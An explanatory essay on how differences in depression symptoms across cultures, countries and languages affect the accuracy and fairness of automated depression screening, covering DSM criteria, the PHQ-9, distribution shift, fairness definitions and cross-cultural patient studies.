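# How cultural and national differences in depression symptoms affect AI mental-health screening

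## Depression, its symptoms and automated screening

Depression is a mental disorder in which low mood or a loss of interest lasts for weeks and brings changes in sleep, appetite, energy or thinking. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) reports that an estimated 290 million people had depression in 2019 and that primary-care doctors recognise only about half of the cases they see. Automated screening is meant to find more of these cases by using software to estimate, from what people write, say or do, who is likely to be depressed. Most screening models learn from examples that come from particular patients in a particular country and language. People with depression do not have or report the same symptoms everywhere, so a model that works for the people it learned from may miss depression in others, or wrongly flag people who do not have it.

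A hypothetical patient visits a primary-care clinic about headaches and poor sleep. For a month she has also been tired, eaten little, been unable to follow a television programme to the end, and stopped caring about the choir she used to sing in. She does not mention the choir or describe herself as sad, and nobody asks about the choir. If no other illness explains all this, she has major depression. Complaints like hers are common enough. Among the 177 Chinese patients with depressive disorder in *Network analysis of somatic symptoms in Chinese patients with depressive disorder*, 76% had trouble sleeping and 37% had headaches.

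Suppose a model reads the transcript of her visit. Chen and colleagues built such a model from counts of words in different categories. Its strongest signs of depression included words related to sadness, mental health, home, memory and substance use. None of its ten most heavily weighted categories covers pain or sleep, so her transcript would probably get a low score. The model also counts the doctor's words, so a conversation about mood might raise the score, but a doctor who hears about headaches has little reason to start one.

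### The diagnosis and the many forms it allows

The usual criteria come from the *DSM*, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, now in its fifth edition. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints them. There are nine symptoms:

1. depressed mood (psychological)
2. loss of interest or pleasure (psychological)
3. change in weight or appetite, in either direction (somatic, meaning bodily)
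4. sleeping too little or too much (somatic)
5. visible restlessness or slowing of movement (somatic)
6. fatigue (somatic)
7. worthlessness or excessive guilt (psychological)
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding (psychological)
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide (psychological)

A diagnosis requires at least five of the nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also be a change from how the person was before, cause significant distress or impairment, and not be explained by a substance or another illness. A past manic episode normally rules out the diagnosis.

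The line between psychological and somatic symptoms is partly a convention. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same division but puts suicidality in its own group. Wherever the line is drawn, pain is not on the list, so the woman's headaches don't count towards her diagnosis.

The rule also favours psychological symptoms over somatic ones. A person can qualify with the five psychological symptoms alone, but not with somatic symptoms alone, because there are only four of them and neither of the two required symptoms is somatic. The instruction to exclude symptoms clearly due to another medical condition adds to this imbalance, because tiredness and poor sleep often have a possible physical explanation.

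Even within one country, two people with the diagnosis can therefore have very few symptoms in common. One might have all five psychological symptoms while the other has loss of interest and the four somatic ones, so they share only loss of interest. Even a shared symptom can take opposite forms, as when one patient hardly sleeps and another sleeps all day. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms, and 227 of them include depressed mood or loss of interest, as the diagnosis requires. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a count of 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people with the diagnosis, an average of fewer than four people per profile. A count can exceed 227 if it separates opposites that the *DSM* combines, such as insomnia and oversleeping.

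### The PHQ-8 and PHQ-9

Screening usually starts with a form, and the most common one in general practice is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) reports a test of the form on 6,000 patients in American clinics. Each item matches one *DSM* symptom, and patients mark how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). Total scores range from 0 to 27, with mild depression starting at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The usual cut-off for a positive screen is 10.

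The woman with headaches might mark 3 for sleep, 3 for energy, and 2 each for appetite, concentration and interest. Her total of 12 would be a positive screen. But if she blames bad nights for her poor concentration and lost interest and marks both as 0, she scores 8, below the cut-off of 10. The highest marks on sleep, energy and appetite add up to 9, so someone with purely physical symptoms would also have to report slowed or restless movement to screen positive.

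The PHQ-8 omits the ninth item of the PHQ-9, on thoughts of death and self-harm, and is scored from 0 to 24. In *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, Wu, Levis and colleagues pooled data from 16,742 people and found that the two total scores had a correlation of 0.996 and the same best cut-off.

A total of 10 is not a diagnosis, though. The PHQ-9 has a second scoring rule, modelled on the *DSM*, which requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. The self-harm item counts if present at all. In the American telephone survey behind *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), only 49.7% of the 17,040 people who scored 10 or more met the equivalent rule for major depression. A dataset that labels everyone with a score of 10 or more "depressed" therefore combines people who meet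 that rule with people who don't.

### How a screening model is built

Developers of automated screening tools have used social media posts, recorded speech, video of facial movement, phone and wearable data, and chats or interviews. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) reviewed 55 studies, of which 21 used text alone, 18 used brain recordings or scans, 15 used a mixture of inputs, and only one used voice alone.

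Besides inputs, a model needs reference labels, the answers it learns to predict. These may come from a clinical interview or a questionnaire. Labels for social media data are often weaker, such as a user's statement that a doctor diagnosed them with depression, or their membership of a support forum.

Chen and colleagues' model shows the steps in order. They took audio recordings of 1,108 visits to 12 clinics in the Puget Sound region of the United States, made between 2002 and 2006, and had software transcribe them. Patients with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more got the label "depressed" (253 of them) and the other 855 got "not depressed". A program called LIWC then worked out what share of each transcript's words fell into categories such as sadness, family or leisure. The model, a logistic regression, turns those shares (x₁, x₂ and so on) into a probability:

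p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training adjusts the constant b and the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A large positive weight on sadness words therefore means that these patients and their doctors talked about sadness more in visits where the patient was depressed. If most of the 253 had talked about headaches, the weights would be different.

The last step is to choose a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Chen and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1, a measure explained below. To test the model, they split the visits into five parts, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing once. This helps detect a model that has only memorised its examples. It cannot show how well the model would work at clinics elsewhere, because all five parts come from the same 12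 clinics.

Large language models, trained on vast amounts of general text, can screen for depression without training on labelled patients. Chen and colleagues told one, GPT-OSS, to act as an experienced psychiatrist and estimate each patient's risk from the transcript. It ranked patients slightly better than the models trained on labelled patients did. Another system, *HiMA-MDD* (2026), uses language models to read an interview and score the PHQ-8 items one by one, citing passages as evidence. In one example, it scores depressed mood at 3, the maximum, citing answers in which the speaker mentions depression and having hit rock bottom. Researchers still need reference labels to measure how accurate these systems are.

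### Measuring accuracy

Kroenke and colleagues had a mental health professional interview 580 of their patients without knowing the patients' PHQ-9 scores. The interviewer found major depression in 41, of whom 36 had scored 10 or more and 5 had scored lower. Among the other 539 patients, 67 had scored 10 or more.

| Measure | What it is | PHQ-9 at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of depressed people flagged: 36 of 41 | 88% |
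| Specificity | share of non-depressed people cleared: 472 of 539 | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged people who are depressed: 36 of 103 | 35% |
| F1 | sensitivity and positive predictive value combined: 2×36 / (2×36 + 67 + 5) | 0.50 |
| AUC | chance that a random depressed person scores above a random non-depressed one | 0.95 |

These figures describe the same test, but a reader who saw only the AUC would think much better of it than one who saw only the F1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a model can rank people well and still flag too many or too few of them. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common depression is. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled 100 studies and estimated sensitivity and specificity at 85% each for the usual cut-off. At those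 rates, they calculated that positive predictive value rises from 23% where 5% of people are depressed to 65% where 25% are.

The form's accuracy also depends on the cut-off and on the interview used as the reference. In the same analysis, a cut-off of 5 identified 98% of people with depression but correctly ruled out only 53% of those without it, while a cut-off of 15 identified 52% and ruled out 96%. The 85% sensitivity was measured against interviews that allow for a clinician's judgement. When the reference was a fully scripted interview that lay staff can give, the same form at the same cut-off had a sensitivity of 64%. Anyone comparing a model's accuracy in two countries therefore needs to check first that both studies used the same kind of label. Negeri and colleagues had too few studies to analyse results by language or country.

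For comparison, Chen and colleagues' word-count model had an AUC of 0.74. At its threshold, it flagged 68% of the depressed patients, and 45% of the patients it flagged were depressed according to the PHQ-9.

### From feeling to label

The woman may have scored low because she feels no sadness, because she feels it but keeps it to herself, or because she expresses it in words the model does not count. If a doctor had recorded her condition as tension headache, a dataset labelled from medical records would list her as not depressed, and her low score would count as correct. Groups of people can differ in what they feel, what they tell a clinician or report on a form, how depression shows in their words, voice or face, and how it is recorded. Any of these differences can create a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the people it later screens, which statisticians call distribution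 shift.

What people feel is the hardest to determine, because nearly all the evidence that symptoms differ between populations relies on what people report. A symptom can also be common in a group without being more common than in other groups. The scoping review *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* found frequent reports of disturbed sleep among people of South Asian descent in English-speaking countries, but the studies that compared them directly with White patients found it no more common in the South Asian group.

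What people report depends on who is asking, how they ask, and whether the people being asked regard depression as an illness. In 12 of the 19 US studies reviewed in *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults*, the communities studied largely did not recognise depression as a distinct condition. *Depression among Asian Americans* (Kalibatseva and Leong, 2011) describes research in which patients reported different symptoms depending on whether they spoke freely, filled in a questionnaire or answered a structured interview.

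The outward signs of depression can even be opposite in different cultural groups. Kalibatseva and Leong also describe an experiment in which depressed European Americans had difficulty showing sadness openly while watching a sad film, whereas depressed East Asians cried more than East Asians who were not depressed. A model trained on the European Americans to treat a still face as a sign of depression would classify the East Asians' tears as a sign of health.

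The diagnostic labels that clinicians record can miss almost everyone who screens positive for depression. Fekadu, Medhin and colleagues (2017), in *Recognition of depression by primary care clinicians in rural Ethiopia*, gave the PHQ-9 to 1,014 people at eight health centres and compared the results with the clinicians' recorded diagnoses. On the questionnaire, 117 people scored 10 or more. The clinicians diagnosed depression in 13 people, only six or seven of whom were among the 117 (the paper gives both numbers). Fekadu and colleagues write that all 13 had presented with psychological symptoms, which would suggest that clinicians missed the others because they presented with bodily complaints. But for three of the 13, the paper lists only headache, fever, or ear and hearing trouble.

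In the same study, the rate of depression varied widely with the definition used. It was 11.6% at a cut-off of 10 and 42.8% at a cut-off of 5, which an earlier study had found to work best in primary care in a neighbouring district. It was 7.1% after an adjustment based on psychiatric nurses' diagnoses in that district, and 3.4% under the *DSM* rule. A developer training a model on these patients would have to choose one of these definitions, and each would produce a different model.

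### Nation, culture, ethnicity, race and language

Studies of group differences seldom measure culture. Instead they use a proxy that is easier to record, such as country, the ethnicity or race marked on a form, or the language of an interview. Culture and these proxies affect a screening model in different ways. A country's health system determines who sees a doctor and whose diagnosis is recorded. Culture is the habits and ideas people use to make sense of distress and decide whom to tell, and it can change within one lifetime. Ethnicity is membership of a group with a sense of common descent and history, while race is a broader social classification by ancestry or appearance. Language determines the words a text model receives and whether patient and clinician understand each other.

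The American category "Asian" hides large differences. Kalibatseva and Leong point out that it includes people with origins in the Far East, Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent, with poverty rates in the 2000 census ranging from 6% among Filipinos to 38% among Hmong. Reported rates of depression also differ within a single ethnic group. Among Chinese Americans, 21.5% of those born in the United States had had a major depressive episode at some point in their lives, compared with 7.7% of those born abroad. The two groups share an ethnicity and a country of residence, but they differ in upbringing and, very likely, in willingness to report symptoms to an interviewer.

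People of the same ethnicity can differ in language. According to *Validity of the Chinese Language Patient Health Questionnaire 2 and 9*, symptoms may go unrecognised more often in Asian patients in the United States who speak limited English than in those who speak it well. Fekadu and colleagues, by contrast, used a single language in an Ethiopian district that is home to Gurage, Oromo and Amhara people. They held all the interviews in Amharic, the official language, and people who did not speak it could not take part. A dataset from that study would be labelled "Ethiopia", although it covers one rural district and leaves out some of its residents.

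Nation, culture, ethnicity and language are even harder to separate when researchers move a model between countries. If a model trained on American posts in English does badly on Chinese posts from Beijing, all four have changed, and probably the website and labelling method too. Researchers can't tell from the drop in accuracy alone which of these changes caused it.

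## How differences in symptoms make a screening model fail unequally

A drop in accuracy between two countries has many possible causes, and some do a model far more harm than others. Probability notation helps to tell them apart. Let X be whatever the model receives about a person, such as the word counts from a clinic visit, and let Y be 1 if the person is depressed and 0 if not. A population then has a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and condition. It splits into factors in two ways:

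P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each input is. P(Y|X) is the chance that a person with a given input is depressed, which is what a screening model tries to estimate. P(Y) is the rate of depression, and P(X|Y) is how common each input is among depressed people and among everyone else.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. A clinic that starts to see older patients may hear more about poor sleep, but the model's estimates stay correct if a given transcript still implies the same chance of depression. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add that the training data must have included inputs of the new kind.

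Under label shift, the prevalence of a condition, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of symptoms given the diagnosis, P(X|Y), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, when a cough is more likely than usual to mean pneumonia, although the disease causes the same symptoms as before. A model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its positive predictive value changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when predicting diagnoses from symptoms, because diseases cause symptoms.

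Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input implies a different chance of depression. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of social withdrawal, which may reflect depression, grief or a local custom of solitude. A model trained on people who withdraw mostly when depressed would wrongly flag people who withdraw by custom. Concept shift overlaps a little with label shift, because a change in the rate of depression also changes P(Y|X). The harder cases of concept shift are those that a change in this rate cannot explain.

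A different symptom profile changes P(X|Y), provided that the symptoms leave some trace in the input. The label-shift assumption therefore fails immediately. Whether the covariate-shift assumption also fails depends on Bayes' rule, written here as odds:

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = P(Y=1) / P(Y=0) × P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)

If depressed people in one country talk less about sadness, the ratio of how often they mention it to how often other people do changes, unless people who are not depressed also talk less about it in the same proportion. A difference in the rate of depression could also cancel the change. But the changes would have to cancel for every possible input, and there's no reason to expect that. This is mathematically impossible when the model has a single informative yes-or-no input and the rate of depression is the same in both countries.

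Castro and colleagues call this kind of change "manifestation shift" and write that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about how the populations differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call it "presentation shift" when two groups have the same rate of illness but P(X|Y) differs.

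### Two populations with the same rate of depression

Two hypothetical populations, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. A simple screening model flags anyone who voices low mood. In A, 80% of depressed people and 10% of other people voice low mood. In B, where people are more reserved about their feelings or notice physical symptoms first, the figures are 40% and 5%.

| | A | B |
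|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Depressed and missed | 20 | 60 |
| Not depressed and not flagged | 810 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% (80/170) | 47% (40/85) |
| Chance of depression if not flagged | 2.4% (20/830) | 6.6% (60/915) |

A clinician who follows up the flagged patients would notice nothing wrong in B, because just under half of them turn out to be depressed, as in A. The harm falls on the 60 depressed people the model doesn't flag, whom the clinician never meets. The woman with headaches in the earlier example would be one of them.

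The last row of the table shows the concept shift. People who voice low mood are equally likely to be depressed in both populations, but people who don't voice it are much more likely to be depressed in B than in A. A model trained on both populations without population labels would give everyone who did not voice low mood a risk of 4.6% (80/1,745), which is too high for A and too low for B.

Wrong assumptions about the shift also produce wrong estimates of how common depression is. Suppose a developer knows how the model performs in A and that it flags 85 of 1,000 people in B, but has no diagnoses from B. If she assumes covariate shift, she will apply A's rates of depression among flagged and unflagged people to B. She will then estimate that 47% of the 85 flagged people and 2.4% of the other 915 are depressed, or 62 people in all, when the true number is 100.

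If she assumes label shift instead, she can use the method that Lipton and colleagues developed. It finds the rate of depression p that would explain the share of people flagged, given the model's known error rates:

0.085 = 0.80 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p)

The solution is p = −2%, which is impossible, so she would at least know that the assumption was false. But if people without depression in B expressed low mood as often as those in A, she would have no such warning. The model would flag 130 people, and the same calculation would give a plausible rate of 4.3%, less than half the true rate.

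Part of the gap in sensitivity in this example arises because fewer people in B mention low mood. Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing groups after reweighting one to match the other on some variable. Reweighting A so that only 8.5% of its people mention low mood, as in B, lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 64%. The remaining difference, from 64% to 40%, arises because people who don't mention low mood are more likely to be depressed in B than in A. Matching the groups on their rate of depression would explain none of the gap, since the rates are already equal.

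### When the reference label misses the same people

So far Y has meant depression itself, but researchers can only test a model against a reference label. Suppose doctors in B diagnose depression only in patients who report low mood. Their records then list 40 people as depressed and the other 60 as healthy.

Tested against those records, the model would flag all 40 recorded cases, for a sensitivity of 100%. Specificity would be 95% (915 of 960), and positive predictive value would still be 47%. By these measures the model would appear to work better in B than in A, and a developer worried about fairness might try to improve it for A.

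The example is extreme, but the mechanism is realistic. In the rural Ethiopian clinics described earlier, clinicians recorded depression in almost none of the people who screened positive on the questionnaire. Questionnaires can have a related fault if equally depressed people in different groups answer the items differently, as a later section explains.

Collecting more training data in B would not help if the labels had this fault. None of the 915 people who keep quiet about their mood has a recorded diagnosis, so a model trained on B's records would estimate their risk at zero. The model trained in A would estimate it at 2.4%, which is closer to the true 6.6%.

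Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *No Fair Lunch* that groups in medical datasets can differ in how common a disease is, how it presents or how doctors label it. These differences can look identical in the data but need different remedies. B's records would look the same whether depression was rare and people always talked about it, or as common as in A but mostly unspoken and undiagnosed. No analysis of the records alone could show which is true. Researchers would have to interview a sample of people without a diagnosis, in a way that doesn't depend on their volunteering low mood.

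Without such interviews, a researcher can still estimate a range for the true sensitivity. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) works out limits for tools that predict reoffending, where the label is an arrest and some offenders escape arrest. Its main analysis assumes that there are hidden offenders but no false arrests. Similar reasoning works for B. If a researcher suspects that the records omit 60 cases but does not know which people they are, up to 45 of them could be among the flagged people whom the records count as healthy. The true sensitivity could then be anything from 40% to 85%. The paper also shows that true sensitivity is lower than measured sensitivity unless hidden cases are at least as easy to flag as recorded ones. Hidden cases of depression are probably harder to flag, because patients who don't mention their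 mood can mislead both the doctor and the model.

Labels can also come from the same material that the model takes as input. Castro and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a skin lesion, which can be labelled with a biopsy result or with a doctor's visual judgement. Editing the photograph could change the doctor's judgement but not the biopsy result. A model trained on visual judgements learns to copy the doctors. Similarly, if annotators mark social media posts that sound depressed, a model trained on those marks learns what sounds depressed to those annotators. Its accuracy against their marks is weak evidence that it can find depressed people who write differently. If annotators in two countries apply different standards, the label also means something different in each country, which Castro and colleagues call "annotation shift".

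According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on algorithmic fairness often acknowledge that their labels might be biased, but few estimate how biased they are.

### Three ways to define fairness

Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of fairness between groups. Three of them matter most here:

- **Equal sensitivity:** a depressed person has the same chance of being flagged in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "equal opportunity".
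- **Equal error rates:** the false negative rate (FNR, the share of depressed people missed) and the false positive rate (FPR, the share of other people flagged) are both the same in every group. Hardt and colleagues call this "equalized odds".
- **Equal predictive value:** a flagged person has the same chance of being depressed in every group. The usual name is "predictive parity".

The model in the example has the same predictive value in A and B, 47%, but its sensitivity and error rates differ. Its false negative rate is 20% in A and 60% in B, and its false positive rate is 10% in A and 5% in B. A company could truthfully advertise the model as fair by one definition even though it missed three times as many depressed people in B as in A. If the company tested the model against B's incomplete records, it could also report that sensitivity was higher in B.

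### Why the definitions conflict

The definitions are connected by an identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. With p for the rate of depression and PPV for positive predictive value:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. In a population of N people, the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. The number wrongly flagged divided by the number correctly flagged is (1 − PPV) / PPV, and rearranging gives the identity. In the example, p / (1 − p) is 1/9 in both populations, and (1 − PPV) / PPV is 90/80 in A and 45/40 in B, or 1.125 in both. So:

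- A: 1/9 × 1.125 × 0.80 = 0.10
- B: 1/9 × 1.125 × 0.40 = 0.05

If p differs between two groups but PPV is the same, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups, because the first factor in the identity differs and something else must differ to balance it. Chouldechova proved this and applied it to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than White defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings can be true. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants had a recorded reoffence, so a tool with equal predictive value was bound to have unequal error rates.

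In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The probabilities should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of people given a 30% risk are positive cases. The average score of positive cases should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of negative cases. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

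The model misses three times as many depressed people in B as in A because the groups differ in their symptoms and the model uses only one symptom. The two theorems are sometimes taken to mean that unequal rates of illness make unequal error rates unavoidable, but neither applies here because A and B have equal rates of depression.

But the excuse would look convincing to anyone using B's incomplete records, in which the rate of depression is 4%, against 10% in A. Since predictive value is 47% in both, the identity would seem to make unequal error rates unavoidable. Fogliato and colleagues tested a version of this with COMPAS by supposing that White defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but had more often avoided arrest. In most of the scenarios they considered, the gaps between the groups became larger.

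When the true rates of depression differ between populations, equal sensitivity and specificity conflict with equal positive predictive value. In a hypothetical third population of 1,000, people voice low mood exactly as they do in A, but 200 are depressed. The model flags 160 of them and 80 people who are not depressed. Sensitivity and specificity are the same as in A, but positive predictive value rises from 47% to 67%. This difference comes from the higher rate of depression, not from bad model design or worse treatment of either population.

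### Which definition suits screening

For a screening tool, equal sensitivity should come first, because the purpose of screening is to find people whom doctors would otherwise miss. A clinician can correct a false alarm at the follow-up appointment, but a person the model fails to flag may not get an appointment. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) also recommends equal sensitivity when false negatives are the greater worry.

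The comparison with courts also favours it. Chouldechova's analysis of harm concerns tools whose high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, so a false positive directly harms the person. She notes that other tools use the rating to decide who gets help. A depression screen is this second kind of tool, as long as a positive result leads to care and doesn't reach an employer or insurer.

False alarms do cause problems, though. Each one takes up a clinician's time, and some lead to unnecessary treatment. Where clinicians are scarce, following up people who are well means longer waits for people who are ill. In some communities, even the suggestion of a mental illness may harm a person's standing. These problems could be worse in B than in A, so a health service in B might reasonably prefer a stricter threshold.

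The model misses 20 cases and raises 90 false alarms in A, and misses 60 cases and raises 45 false alarms in B. If one missed case is as bad as c false alarms, the total harm is 20c + 90 in A and 60c + 45 in B. The model therefore serves B worse if a missed case is more than 1.125 times as bad as a false alarm, which almost anyone who supports screening would accept.

But equalising sensitivity without improving the model can produce many more false alarms. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust a finished model's outputs so that its error rates match across groups, if necessary by making some decisions at random. A model with only one yes-or-no input can reach 80% sensitivity in B only by flagging some people at random. To find 40 more cases, the clinic would have to flag two-thirds (610) of the 915 people who did not voice low mood. Positive predictive value would fall from 47% to 12%,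 with about 14 false alarms for each extra case found.

The easier way to make the model perform equally in both clinics is to make it worse in A. If the clinic in A ignored half of its flags at random, it would find 40 depressed people and raise 45 false alarms, the same as the clinic in B. Sensitivity, error rates and predictive value would then all be equal, but 40 more depressed people in A would go unnoticed and nobody in B would be better off. Equality between groups is therefore not enough as a target. A more sensible requirement is a minimum sensitivity in every population, with the false positive rate and predictive value also reported so that clinics know how much follow-up work to expect.

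Telling the model which population a person comes from would not meet that requirement either. The model could correctly give silent people in B a risk of 6.6% instead of 2.4%, which would fix its calibration, but the clinic would still flag the same people at any threshold between 6.6% and 47%. To find the 60 people, the model needs inputs that reflect how they experience or describe depression, such as headaches or poor sleep.

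Jones and colleagues and Pfohl and colleagues both object to using equal performance as a test of fairness. Jones and colleagues argue that a disease that presents differently in different groups may not be equally predictable in all of them. They give the example of breast cancer, which appears differently in men and women because of differences in breast density. Pfohl and colleagues show that under presentation shift, even the best possible model, fitted to unlimited and representative data, will not generally have equal error rates, so a gap in sensitivity doesn't prove that a developer did something wrong.

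This is a good argument against treating a gap as a measure of the developer's carelessness, but a weaker one against measuring the gap at all. Whatever the cause, 60 people in B get no follow-up, and a health service deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know that. The gap may also be a reason to use a different method in B or add questions to the existing one. Pfohl and colleagues themselves recommend keeping comparisons between groups and adding analyses that help explain them.

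### Why fairness may not carry over

A model that works equally well for men and women in A may not do so in B. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) shows that equal error rates carry over if people of the same group and with the same condition produce the same distribution of inputs in both places. In symbols, this means that P(X|Y,G) is the same in A and B, where G is the group, here men or women.

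A difference in symptom profile breaks this condition. Suppose 80% of depressed women and 80% of depressed men in A report low mood, but in B only 60% of depressed women and 20% of depressed men do. If half the depressed people in B are men, overall sensitivity there is still 40%. But the model, which detected depression equally well in both sexes in A, now finds three times as many depressed women as men.

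Schrouff and colleagues found real failures of this kind in two other areas of medicine. They trained a model on 12,024 cases from 17 American sites to recognise skin conditions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American cases, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of skin conditions, and the photographs differed too, so several kinds of shift occurred at once. Schrouff and colleagues call such shifts "compound" and point out that many correction methods assume only one kind.

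Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units at the same medical centre. An adjustment to equalise error rates across age groups cut the largest accuracy gap in the general units from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment widened the gap from about 7 points to 11.4 and roughly tripled the difference in error rates. A fairness correction that works where the developer tests it can increase unfairness elsewhere.

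Neither model concerned depression, and the groups differed by age and sex, not culture. The study shows that such failures happen in practice, but not how large they would be in a depression screen.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) later made the condition more precise in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They studied what happens when the rate of an illness changes by different amounts in different groups while its presentation within each group stays the same. They proved that equal error rates stay equal across groups, but equal predictive values may not. By the same mathematics, unequal error rates stay unequal. If depression in B doubled to 20% and people talked about it as before, the model's sensitivity would still be 40%. Its positive predictive value would rise from 47% to 67%, so someone tracking only that value would think the model had improved.

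Asiaee and Aryan give symptoms as an example of something likely to stay stable once the disease and the patient's demographic group are known. This is plausible for one hospital over a few years, but much less safe to assume between countries, where two people with the same recorded ethnicity may have grown up with different ideas of what to tell a doctor.

Schrouff and colleagues advise developers to collect data early from the places where they expect to use a model, to test which parts of the distribution have changed. Their tests need both inputs and labels from the new place. For depression, someone has to diagnose a sample of people there, including people who have not reported low mood.

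## Comparisons of patients across countries

For *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982), the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman examined 100 outpatients at the Hunan Medical College in China who had a diagnosis of neurasthenia. This condition overlaps with depression but centres on fatigue, poor sleep and muscle pain. By the American criteria of the time, 87 of the patients had major depression.

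Chinese doctors at the time often diagnosed neurasthenia and seldom diagnosed depression. Parker, Cheah and Roy (2001), in *Do the Chinese somatize depression?*, cite Kleinman's finding that 1% of patients at a Chinese psychiatric clinic were diagnosed with depression and 30% with neurasthenia. If Kleinman's 100 patients were typical of the clinic's neurasthenia patients, the clinic had about 26 undiagnosed cases of depression for every diagnosed one.

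Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"*, report that Kleinman's patients complained of headaches (90%), insomnia (78%), dizziness (73%) and pain (48%). Only 9% complained of depressed mood, but more may have felt low, since all 87 must have had low mood or loss of interest to meet the criteria. Kleinman had also chosen patients whose diagnosis is largely defined by bodily complaints, and he had no comparison group from another country.

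Kleinman treated the depressed patients with antidepressants, and 70% of them improved substantially. This fits a diagnosis of depression but doesn't prove it, because the same drugs can help with anxiety and chronic pain, which many of these patients also had. A smaller share sought less help afterward, and an even smaller share felt that their problems at work or at home had eased. For three-quarters of the 100 patients, the social uses of being ill mainly concerned work. Kleinman concluded that neurasthenia was most usefully seen as a culturally shaped experience of illness, which could accompany depression or another disease, or be an accepted way of expressing distress. Relabeling all these patients' neurasthenia as depression would give a developer more positive examples, but it would leave out part of what was wrong.

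### Malaysian Chinese and Australian outpatients

Unlike Kleinman, Parker and colleagues had a comparison group. They recruited 50 Chinese outpatients in the Kinta district of Malaysia and 50 white outpatients from Parker's practice in Australia, all with major depression. Both groups had an average age of 44 and a similar share of women. Each patient named the main symptom that led them to see the psychiatrist, then marked how often they had experienced each of 39 listed symptoms in the past week.

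| | Malaysian Chinese | Australian |
|---|---|---|
| *Main complaint* | | |
| Somatic | 60% | 13% |
| Mood | 25% | 47% |
| *Reported when shown the list* | | |
| Insomnia | 84% | 86% |
| Fatigue | 92% | 98% |
| Body aches and pains | 64% | 64% |
| Chest pain | 62% | 33% |
| Depressed mood | 70% | 98% |
| Feeling helpless or hopeless | 36% | 94% |

The rest of the table changes how to interpret the top row, which is the one people usually quote. Most of the Malaysian patients reported depressed mood when they saw it on a list, and the Australians had as much insomnia, fatigue and general pain as the Malaysians did. When Parker and colleagues combined the items into a somatic score and a psychological score, the gap between the groups was about three times as large on the psychological score, so the Malaysians differed mainly in reporting fewer psychological symptoms.

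Their total scores were therefore lower than the Australians' (38.9 against 54.2), although their psychiatrist had rated them as more severely depressed (2.0 against 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3). A different psychiatrist rated each group, with no shared criteria, so the ratings are weak evidence. But if the ratings are right, the more depressed group scored lower on the questionnaire.

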